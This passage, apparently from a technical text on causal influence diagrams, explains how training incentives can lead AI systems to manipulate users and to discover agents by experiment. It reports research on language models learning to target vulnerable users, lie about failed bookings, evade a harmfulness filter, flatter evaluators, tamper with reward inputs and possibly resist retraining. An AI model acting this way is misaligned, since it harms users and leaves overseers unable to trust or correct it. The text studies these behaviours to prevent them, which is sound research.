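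Finding no incentive to control a variable does not show that the system will not influence it. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same actions as an incentive to control another. Suppose a platform rewards its system for the time users spend on the site instead of for clicks. If angry users stay longer, and the posts that make them angry also make them extreme, the system may polarise users even when their opinions have no effect on the reward.

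### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training leads systems to act on such incentives. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They used 28 scenarios of four kinds, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

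In the diagram for this experiment, the model's reply is the decision and the user's rating is the utility. The last column of the table shows which part of the user's state, if any, a reply could change to raise the rating.

| Type of scenario | What the model learned to do | Variable between reply and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear it | None needed |
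| Booking a ticket | Hide a failed booking, or talk the user out of booking | User's belief about the booking, or wish to book |
| Advice on a risky act, such as a first cigarette | Leave out the harms, so that users were more likely to go ahead | User's action and how they felt afterwards |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with even the most extreme views | None needed |

The advice scenarios are closest to the polarising post. The simulated users were undecided, and if they went ahead with the harmful act, they had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to get them to go ahead more often. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. In the therapy and political scenarios, the model wrote a single reply to someone whose wishes or opinions were already clear. It could get a good rating by flattering them without changing them,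 so these results are weaker evidence of an incentive to influence users.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model almost never showed most of them and the training method found new strategies only by random sampling. With such a method, an incentive affects training only if the system happens to try the rewarded behaviour. The researchers saw similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and, in preliminary tests, with a different training method. They attribute the behaviours to the imperfect ratings and expect stronger training methods to make the behaviours more effective.

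They also varied how many of the therapy users were vulnerable. Vulnerable users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Other users seemed independent and did not reward such replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. A user's vulnerability helps the model decide whom to target, but the model cannot change it because it is already fixed when the model replies. In the terms of the diagram, vulnerability can therefore have a response incentive but no instrumental control incentive.

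Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. When allowed to reason privately before replying, a trained model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive.

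Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another attempt, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking scenarios, this stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter missed this tactic, and training still rewarded the model for influencing users.

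All of these conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments show that models can learn to influence a user within a conversation, but they provide little evidence about whether opinions change gradually over months of use. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how such changes could build up across training rounds. Developers train models on people's preferences, the models' outputs influence those preferences, and the next round of training uses the changed preferences. According to the paper, this influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

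Using simulated users is a further limitation because real people may know things that a simulated user does not, as *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) points out. That paper reports that models became misaligned when trained to compete for simulated audiences. It calls for tests with real human feedback, since real users might penalise made-up information. Williams and colleagues cite some existing evidence from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who rated their answers, though with less at stake.

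With simulated users, researchers can at least run the nested counterfactual directly. In the advice scenarios, they could keep the trained model's replies but make each user act as they would have after the original model's replies. Any fall in ratings would measure how much of the reward came from changing what users did, as the fall from 0.70 to 0.45 does for the recommender.

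## Testing whether the system gains by influencing its observations

A recommender that uses a user's profile to choose posts would get more clicks if the profile were more accurate. But a diagram with one decision cannot show an instrumental control incentive on that profile. Such an incentive requires a path from the choice of post to the profile. The information link already runs from the profile to that choice, so the path would create a cycle, which causal influence diagrams don't allow.

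The ban on loops reflects the order of events, since a post cannot change a profile that the system has already read. The post might change the profile used to choose the next one, but a diagram with one decision and one profile cannot represent that effect.

An analyst can represent a system's influence on its observations by adding an earlier decision that changes what a later decision observes. The analyst can also place the observation after the action, where the developers use it to score the system.

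### A question that improves the reply

Suppose an assistant writes letters for users, who are equally likely to want a formal letter or a friendly one. It first sends either a plain acknowledgement or a clarifying question. The user's reply indicates the right kind of letter 70% of the time after an acknowledgement and 95% of the time after a question. The assistant reads the reply, writes the letter, and succeeds if the letter is the kind the user wanted.

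```
 message ──▶ reply ──▶ letter ──▶ success
               ▲                     ▲
               │                     │
              wish ──────────────────┘
```

The message and the letter are both decisions, so we fix a policy for the letter and treat that policy as part of the world. Everitt and colleagues credit this method to Shachter (2016). The best policy is to write the kind of letter that the reply indicates, because the reply is right more than half the time after either message. With that policy fixed, the letter becomes a chance node that copies the reply, and the message is the only decision left. The diagram contains the path message → reply → letter → success, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the reply.

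The assistant succeeds with probability 0.70 after an acknowledgement and 0.95 after a question, so the optimal policy is to ask. If it asked but got the reply that an acknowledgement would have produced, its probability of success would be only 0.70. The whole gain of 0.25 therefore comes from the question's effect on the reply.

As with the combination lock, this result depends on the policy we fill in. An assistant that always wrote formal letters would succeed half the time after either message, so it would gain nothing from a better reply. A faulty assistant that wrote the opposite of what the reply indicated would succeed with probability 0.30 after an acknowledgement and 0.05 after a question, so it would do best to send the acknowledgement and keep the reply vague.

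*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers an observation that, in the graph, affects utility only through the system's own later actions. If those actions make good use of the observation, the system's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. The reply is an observation of this kind, since it affects success only through the letter. The system's methods can still be objectionable, and the paper gives the example of a system that forcefully interrogates a user to learn their preferences.

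### A report that determines the score

Now suppose the assistant can do honest work or flatter the user. Honest work satisfies the user with probability 0.7, and the user then accurately reports whether they are satisfied. Flattery satisfies the user with probability 0.4 but produces a good report with probability 0.9. The assistant never reads the report, so the diagram has no loop.

```
 action ──▶ satisfaction ──▶ report ──▶ score
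    │                          ▲
    └──────────────────────────┘
```

| Action | Expected score if a good report earns 1 | Expected score if satisfaction earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flattery | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When the report determines the score, the optimal policy is flattery, which scores 0.9. It would score only 0.7 if the report were what honest work would have produced, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the report. When satisfaction determines the score, the optimal policy is honest work. No arrow leads from the report to the score, so changing the report cannot affect the score, whatever the numbers. The incentive is then on satisfaction, because honest work would score 0.4 instead of 0.7 if it satisfied users only as often as flattery does.

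Scoring an assistant on what users report can also remove any incentive to satisfy them. If 90% of flattered users give good reports whether or not they are satisfied, a flattering assistant gains nothing by satisfying more of them.

Developers often combine several signals. Suppose a fraction w of the score depends on the report and the rest on a reliable measure of satisfaction. Honest work still scores 0.7, while flattery scores 0.4 + 0.5w, so flattery becomes the better policy once w exceeds 0.6. A modest change in the weights can therefore change which policy is optimal.

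Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. This matches an increase in w, although the explanation does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes in the update.

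*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result about training on human feedback, which is that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers the model gives before this training. If our assistant starts out flattering half the time, flattering answers receive 56% of the good reports, so training on reports will favour flattery. If flattered users reported accurately, the share would be 36%.

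### The same arrows can improve or corrupt an observation

That last variant has the same graph as the original. With accurate reports, flattery would earn 0.4 and honest work 0.7, so honest work would be optimal even though the developers score the report. The report would still have an instrumental control incentive, because honest work would earn only 0.4 with the report that flattery would have produced. Similarly, the user's reply has an instrumental control incentive in the clarifying question example. The test cannot distinguish a system that gains by improving an observation from one that gains by corrupting it. To tell them apart, we have to look at the functions, in particular at how each action changes the relationship between the observation and the fact it should reflect.

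*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a software agent that works in a user's terminal while a human evaluator sees only a log file. When the evaluator's judgement determines the reward, the agent can gain by hiding errors so that the evaluator overestimates its work, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The paper also describes the opposite failure, overjustification. If the evaluator is too sceptical, the agent may try to avoid a low rating by producing detailed logs that the evaluator would prefer not to see, which leaves the evaluator better informed but with a worse result.

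*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that have the same goal as the human. In one example, an assistant can switch on logging before it installs software, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human should decline and get 0. With a log, the human can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches on logging, which reveals its own failures.

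However, an assistant that shares the human's goal can still have reason to hide information from them. In another example, a human asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it has no other way to tell the human, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution without such interference always exists if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages. These results assume that the human acts optimally. A person who makes more mistakes when options are close in value can sometimes do better with a short summary than with the full details.

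Even when a measurement is accurate, a system may gain by changing the fact being measured. Everitt and colleagues (2019) discuss a question-answering system that earns reward when its forecasts come true. If investors trust it, a forecast that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy. They analyse a remedy by Stuart Armstrong, the counterfactual oracle, in which a biased coin toss determines whether anyone reads each answer. The reward is always 0 when people read the answer, so the system can earn reward only for the accuracy of unread answers, which cannot affect the outcome.

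### Tampering with a reward function's inputs

The flattering assistant raises its score by changing the report, but it could also try to change how reports are scored. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat these as separate problems. A reward function is typically a computer program that converts information about the world into a number. Reward function tampering means inappropriately influencing that program or the feedback that developers use to update it. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score.

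Input tampering gives the program misleading information without changing it. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and it stops driving.

Everitt and colleagues model input tampering by adding a node for the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and the observation that the reward function receives. The dangerous path runs from the action to this relationship, then to the observation and the reward. Some changes to the relationship are harmless, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else. An agent tampers only if it pushes the relationship outside the range that the designers intended. For example, a user's report remains an accurate sign of satisfaction when the agent does honest work, but flattery makes the report good in most cases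 whether or not the user is satisfied.

The paper illustrates this with a simple grid world. An agent earns reward for each diamond that its latest observation shows in a goal area. By visiting a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Tampering has a drawback if the agent also needs the observation to find its way. The flattering assistant doesn't have this problem because it does not use the report.

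One solution is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably performs the task, a reward function can reward following that policy and nothing else. But anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the policy directly.

The paper's other solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The grid-world agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fake ones, and it can later clear its view. Tracking the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict the agent's future observations. Adding a fake diamond earns no reward because it changes what the agent sees without changing its belief about the real diamonds.

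This remedy works only under several conditions:

- The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could gain by entering belief states that the function misreads.
- Observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has completed the task. A model trained to predict observations has no reason to represent facts that never affect them.
- The agent must not gain by altering the model that produces its beliefs. The paper achieves this by having the agent plan as if its present model will guide all its future actions. It also assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

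If the agent instead considers how a new model would change its behaviour, it may gain by keeping its current model, which could mean resisting further training.

For the letter-writing assistant, a reward based on accurate beliefs about satisfaction would again be 0.7 for honest work and 0.4 for flattery. But if user reports are the assistant's only evidence of satisfaction, learning to predict them is unlikely to make it represent satisfaction separately. Everitt and colleagues derive these conditions from diagrams and leave open how easily developers could build such a reward function.

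### Reporting beliefs or predicting the evaluator

A reward based on a system's beliefs requires a way to read them, and the simplest would be to ask the system. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains why this is difficult. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, and the model may represent the tampering even though the footage does not show it. The problem is how to train the model to report it.

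Friedl and colleagues use CIDs to prove limits on such training. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable value under the system's own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its evaluator would believe.

For example, suppose a system labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and earns reward when its label matches an engineer's. 10% of the training examples contain a subtle fault that the system can detect but the engineer always misses. Honest labels then match the engineer's 90% of the time, while an evaluation simulator's labels match every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal under the training reward is dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer instead mislabelled a random 10% of examples, the honest label would still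 be the best guess at the engineer's.

Developers might respond by training only on code that the engineer can judge correctly. An honest system and an evaluation simulator would then both match every label, so training rewards could not distinguish them. They would differ only later, on code with a fault that the engineer would miss. The impossibility theorem covers this case. It applies to training strategies that may produce any system that performs optimally in training. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a broader result about any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere.

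Rewarding true answers is still useful where the evaluator can check them. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

All these results assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of these variables, and that the system does not misperceive its inputs. The theorem about predictable mistakes and the one about true answers also assume that there is a single decision and a single utility node, that the best policy changes when the environment changes in certain ways, and that the system's answer does not influence anything else that affects its reward.

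This last assumption excludes the flattering assistant, whose action changes the user's report. It also means that no path leads from the system's answer to the evaluator's belief, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on that belief. The evaluation simulator gains by predicting the evaluator without influencing anyone, so removing every incentive to influence overseers would not be enough to make a system honest.

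The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that the training strategy treats all systems that perform optimally in training alike. Developers might therefore avoid an evaluation simulator by using a method that favours honest systems on grounds other than performance, such as their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide this feedback, but they do not offer a solution of their own.

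## Checking the diagram by changing how the world works

The incentive tests so far all start from a diagram in which someone has already marked the decisions and utilities. Marking them is easy for the recommender, whose developers know which part of the system picks posts and what they reward. It is harder when a system has several parts trained on different signals, or when several systems interact, and wrong marks can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find the decisions and utilities by experiment.

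They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. To tell them apart, we have to change the world and see whether the behaviour changes too.

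An earlier definition of an agent, by Orseau and colleagues (2018), is based instead on how much an objective helps to compress a description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends only on what the system actually does, so the definition may count the rock as an agent. An objective also can do little to compress the description when the system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because that description is already as short as it can be.

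### Mechanism nodes

In an ordinary causal influence diagram, how opinions respond to posts is fixed. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism node for each variable that represents how the variable depends on its causes. In the recommender, the mechanism node for opinion contains the share of extreme users after each type of post, and the one for click contains the four click probabilities. The mechanism node for a decision is the policy. The original variables are called object-level variables to distinguish them from mechanisms.

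Hammond and colleagues developed this formalism for causal games, which are diagrams with several agents. Kenton and colleagues use a version without labels for decisions and utilities, since the experiments should reveal those. Dawid's 2002 diagrams already had nodes for the rules, but no arrows between those nodes.

Many causal research methods assume that no such arrows exist. For example, the rule that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. This assumption fails for agents because an agent's policy depends on how the rest of the world works. An arrow from another mechanism to a policy represents this dependence.

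### Changes before and after the policy is chosen

Suppose extreme users start to click exactly as moderate users do, which makes the balanced post the better choice. If this happens after training has fixed the recommender's policy, the system will keep showing the polarising post and get 0.40 clicks per user. If it happens before training, the system will learn to show the balanced post and get 0.50.

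Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of change a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. A post-policy intervention acts on an object-level variable and leaves every policy unchanged. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism node, so its effects can reach the policy through the arrows between mechanisms. The distinction depends on whether the agent can take the change into account when it forms its policy, not on when the change occurs during play.

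They illustrate the difference with a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, and a firm's automated hiring system. The worker decides whether to go to university, and the system decides whether to offer a job after seeing that choice. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge, the hiring rule stays the same. The worker's expected wellbeing is then −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which hiring rule was in place. If a lottery instead determines who attends, and the firm knows this, the firm can no longer infer anything about the worker's temperament from a degree. The best hiring rule is then to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected wellbeing is 4.25.

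With several agents, some may know about a change while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the formalism to such cases by letting each agent respond only to the changes it can see.

Mechanism nodes also help describe a system whose actions a human can override, which Langlois and Everitt studied in 2021. Their diagram had an arrow from the override to the policy, which a reader could take to mean that the system knows about an override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues instead draw an arrow between mechanisms, from the rule for overrides to the policy. A system trained under frequent overrides may learn a different policy, even though it never knows whether the human will override a particular action.

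### The mouse on the ice

In the main worked example by Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not.

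If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its probability of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. The table shows how these results change when we vary the probability of slipping and the probability that the cheese is on the right.

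| Probability of slipping | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

If p is the probability that the mouse keeps its footing and q the probability that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of going right is

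$$(2p - 1)(2q - 1).$$

The best move therefore reverses when only one of the two probabilities crosses one half. If both cross, the best move doesn't change. Making the ice a little more slippery also leaves it unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only small changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't respond to the ice.

Because a large enough change in either probability can reverse the best move, the graph has arrows from both mechanisms to the mouse's policy.

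```
     ┌─────────────────────────────────────┐
     ▼                                     │
  policy ◀───────── slip rule         cheese rule
     │                  │                  │
     ▼                  ▼                  ▼
   move ──────────▶ position ─────────▶ cheese
```

The bottom row is the ordinary causal graph, in which "cheese" means whether the mouse gets it. The arrows into the policy run backward in time, from results to the mouse's rule for choosing. This is possible because the mouse plays many times. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can learn from earlier rounds, and the experimenter records the policy it settles on. A change to an object-level variable applies only in a single later round, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt.

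### From experiments to a diagram

The first algorithm considers every pair of nodes, including the mechanisms. It holds all the other nodes fixed by intervention, so that any influence it finds is direct. It then varies one node of the pair and draws an arrow from that node to the other if the other changes. To test the arrow from the slip rule to the policy, for example, we could keep the probability that the cheese is on the right at 0.9 and raise the probability of slipping from 0.25 to 0.75. The mouse switches from right to left, so the arrow exists.

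The arrows alone don't show the mouse's goal. The mouse responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, but it cares about its own position only as a way to get the cheese. To separate means from ends, the algorithm cuts variables off from their effects and checks which responses remain. It cuts a link by giving the affected variable a new rule that ignores its causes, and the agent must be able to adapt to that rule.

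An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything downstream.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V itself no longer affects anything downstream.

Suppose a coin toss determines whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the slip rule fails the first condition. The arrow from the cheese rule passes, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph to cut. It also passes the second condition, because if a coin toss determined the mouse's position regardless of its choice, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese.

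The second condition excludes variables that change for some other reason. For example, a lamp above the squares might share a circuit with the cheese dispenser and burn more dimly when the cheese is usually on the left. The lamp's brightness would still depend on the cheese rule even if the brightness affected nothing, so the lamp is not a decision.

A second algorithm then labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge leads out of it. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges to the same agent. For the mouse, this recovers the original diagram, with the move as the decision, position as a chance node and getting the cheese as the utility. If the experiments reveal no arrows between mechanisms, the system contains no agents and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

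The same procedure works for the recommender. The polarising post gets more clicks than the balanced one only if more than 16% of users are extreme after seeing it. If we lowered that share from 60% to 10% and retrained the system, it would switch to the balanced post, so there is an arrow from the opinion mechanism to the policy. Now suppose that half of all users click regardless of what they see or believe. A system rewarded only for clicks would stop responding to how posts change opinions, so the arrow is not terminal and opinion is a means to clicks.

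If the system kept responding, opinion would count as a utility in this experiment. Training might be rewarding extreme opinions directly, or rewarding something the diagram leaves out, such as the time that users with those opinions spend on the site.

Kenton and colleagues suggest using such responses to test whether a system influences something deliberately or incidentally. In the earlier variant of the recommender where opinions do not affect clicks, the polarisation was a side effect. With those click rates held fixed, no change in how posts affect opinions would alter the policy. The discovery algorithm would still draw the arrow, because it tries every click rule and the policy responds under some of them.

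A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, from a finished diagram to the arrows between mechanisms. It gives a variable an imaginary extra parent, which stands for the variable's mechanism, and checks whether the decision and its observations d-separate this parent from the utilities downstream of the decision. If they do not, the algorithm draws an arrow from the variable's mechanism to the policy. In the grade prediction example, the diagram implies that changing the proportion of women among applicants would not affect the best prediction rule. If retraining on a different mix of applicants did change the rule, either the diagram would be wrong or the system would violate one of the method's assumptions.

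### What the method assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with paths leading from decisions to utilities, and no other agent belongs to that group. This excludes agents that share a utility and agents whose decisions do not lead to their own utility. It also excludes an agent with two unrelated tasks, since no experiment could distinguish it from two agents with one task each.
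- Agents respond optimally to every change, even in situations that never arise. This excludes half-trained systems and systems that are unaware of the change.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. Without this assumption, a mouse that was as likely to find the cheese on either side might switch sides for no reason, and the experimenter would draw a spurious arrow.
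- Only decisions have terminal edges pointing into their mechanisms. This excludes a chance variable whose rule someone outside the diagram adjusts to get a particular result.
- The experimenter can replace any variable's rule with any deterministic function of its causes. This excludes experiments that can make the ice only slightly more slippery.

Weaker conditions are enough if the analyst can accept that the method may mislabel some other variables as decisions. The method will still find a decision if the graph includes the decision's utility, or a variable on the way to it, and if the experimenter can make some change there that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

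The second assumption is demanding. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A system that adapts to only a few changes may have learned much less, so experiments on it could miss arrows.

### Two systems that the method gets wrong

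Kenton and colleagues describe two cases where the method fails, both of which violate the first assumption. In one, a human and a robot share a utility. The human knows what they want, while the robot can only observe the human's actions, and each of them acts twice. The first algorithm finds the right arrows between mechanisms, but terminal edges connect the shared utility to all four decisions, so the second algorithm assigns all four to a single agent. This is a serious limitation for studying AI assistants, because it hides the difference between what the human knows and what the robot knows. Kenton and colleagues suggest that testing what each decision-maker remembers might separate the human from the robot.

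The other failure occurs when an agent's decision affects its utility only through someone else's response to its policy. For example, a tax inspector might want firms to file honest returns. By the time she audits a firm, it has already filed, so the audit affects the firm's profits but not its honesty. Her policy can still affect honesty, because a firm that knows how often she audits will take this into account when it files.

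```
 audit ──▶ firm's profit ◀── return ──▶ honest filing
```

The second assumption defines an optimal response as one that takes the firm's policy as given. No path leads from the audit to honest filing, so under this definition the inspector has no reason to prefer one audit policy to another. The experiments therefore show no terminal edge into her policy. The resulting diagram correctly shows the firm as an agent but shows both the audit and honest filing as chance nodes. A real inspector would think about how firms react, and an AI system might also learn to influence others through its policy. Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems would learn to do this.

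### The choice of variables

The results also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. Omitting only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while omitting only correctness makes it the utility. Each description is reasonable, but if the analyst omits the true utility, a means to it will be labelled as the utility.

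In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw its boundary, which variables to use, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

Ryan Carey raised a related objection in the comments on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), the forum post that announced the method. The algorithms require labels showing which variables are mechanisms, but physical systems don't come with such labels. Carey asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He concluded that the definition shows how hard agents are to identify more than how to identify them in practice.

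Tom Everitt, a co-author of the method, agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that the division arises naturally when a game repeats. The paper's example is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the reward in the first, which depends on the reward rule. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow runs from the reward rule to the policy. We then merge the two rounds, so that changing a mechanism means changing it in both rounds, while observing it means looking only at the second. This works well for a system that learns over many rounds, but it doesn't settle what counts as a round for an animal or a person.

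### Running the experiments on a real system

For a machine learning system, changing a mechanism before the policy is chosen generally means retraining, because a policy that no longer learns cannot adapt to the change. Some mechanisms are easy to change. Developers write the reward function, so they can alter it. They can also make the reward independent of users by replacing recorded clicks with random ones. In a simulation, they can change the users too, as Williams and colleagues did when they retrained language models with different shares of vulnerable users.

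Whether a recommender gains by influencing its users depends most on how posts change their opinions. No platform can set this mechanism in real people, and it would be wrong to try. Developers could vary it in a simulation, but the result would depend on how well the simulated users represent real ones. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available, and leave discovering agents from ordinary observations to future work.

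In the forum discussion, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, which matches the number of pairs to test. The number of experiments can grow much faster, because each pair may have to be tested under many settings of the other variables. In the recommender, opinion can depend on the post through 4 deterministic rules, and a click can depend on post and opinion through 16. Two well-chosen training runs can establish the arrow from the opinion mechanism to the policy, but showing that it is absent could take runs on all 64 combinations of rules.

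Kenton suggests grouping variables together when the check takes too much work. He expects the grouped diagram to still show whether the system contains any agents, but not how many there are or which variables are decisions. An analyst who can compute the best policies from a model can also save work by splitting the model into parts and solving them separately. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) shows how to do this for some single-agent models.

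Language-model agents can sometimes adapt without retraining, so the experiments would take less compute, but they often fail to notice changes. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests such agents in environments whose rules change partway through. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, the agents gave the same account of the environment before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. If an agent's behaviour stays the same in such a test, the experimenter has to check whether the agent knew about the change before concluding that an arrow is missing.

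Kenton and colleagues also recommend thought experiments, which avoid these drawbacks. An analyst who knows how developers trained a system can often work out whether it would have learned something different if the world worked differently. Kenton and colleagues use this reasoning to correct earlier diagrams of a recommender trained on a model of its users and of a learner with two separately trained parts. Everitt thinks the work's main value is conceptual and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant.

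### Later work on groups and degrees of agency

Other researchers have since used the definition and the graphs for different purposes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on the definition. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score for how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility.

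*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) applies the graphs to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor decides what to put in a box after forecasting whether a player will take only that box or a second one too. The forecast comes before the choice, so the choice cannot cause it. With a mechanism node for the player's policy, the graph can show that the policy influences both the forecast and the choice.

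In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group counts as a single agent. If an agent is any system that maximises some utility, then everything qualifies, even a rock, because every policy maximises a constant utility. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

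They then compare a detailed model of the individuals with a simpler model in which each group is one agent. The simpler model is valid if it gives the right results both in the original situation and under interventions. They also prove that agency cannot emerge from grouping under three conditions. A node in the simpler model is at most a trivial agent if none of the mechanisms behind it respond to any others, the simpler model keeps all the information in the node's causes, and every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model.

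Researchers tested the approach by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this reduced errors by 88.6% when countries chose the median vote, and by 95.0% under a voting system that charges citizens for the harm their votes cause others. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, it increased errors by 9.3%.

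## Two diagrams that gave misleading answers

A diagram can have all its arrows correct and still lead an analyst to wrongly conclude that a system has no incentive to influence its users. Kenton and colleagues discuss two cases where this happens because the diagram shows something that adapts during training as a fixed part of the world.

### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to remove a recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions. The platform would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. The recommender also uses this model when it picks a post.

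```
 starting opinion ──▶ user model ──▶ predicted clicks
        │                  │                 ▲
        │                  ▼                 │
        │                 post ──────────────┘
        ▼                  │
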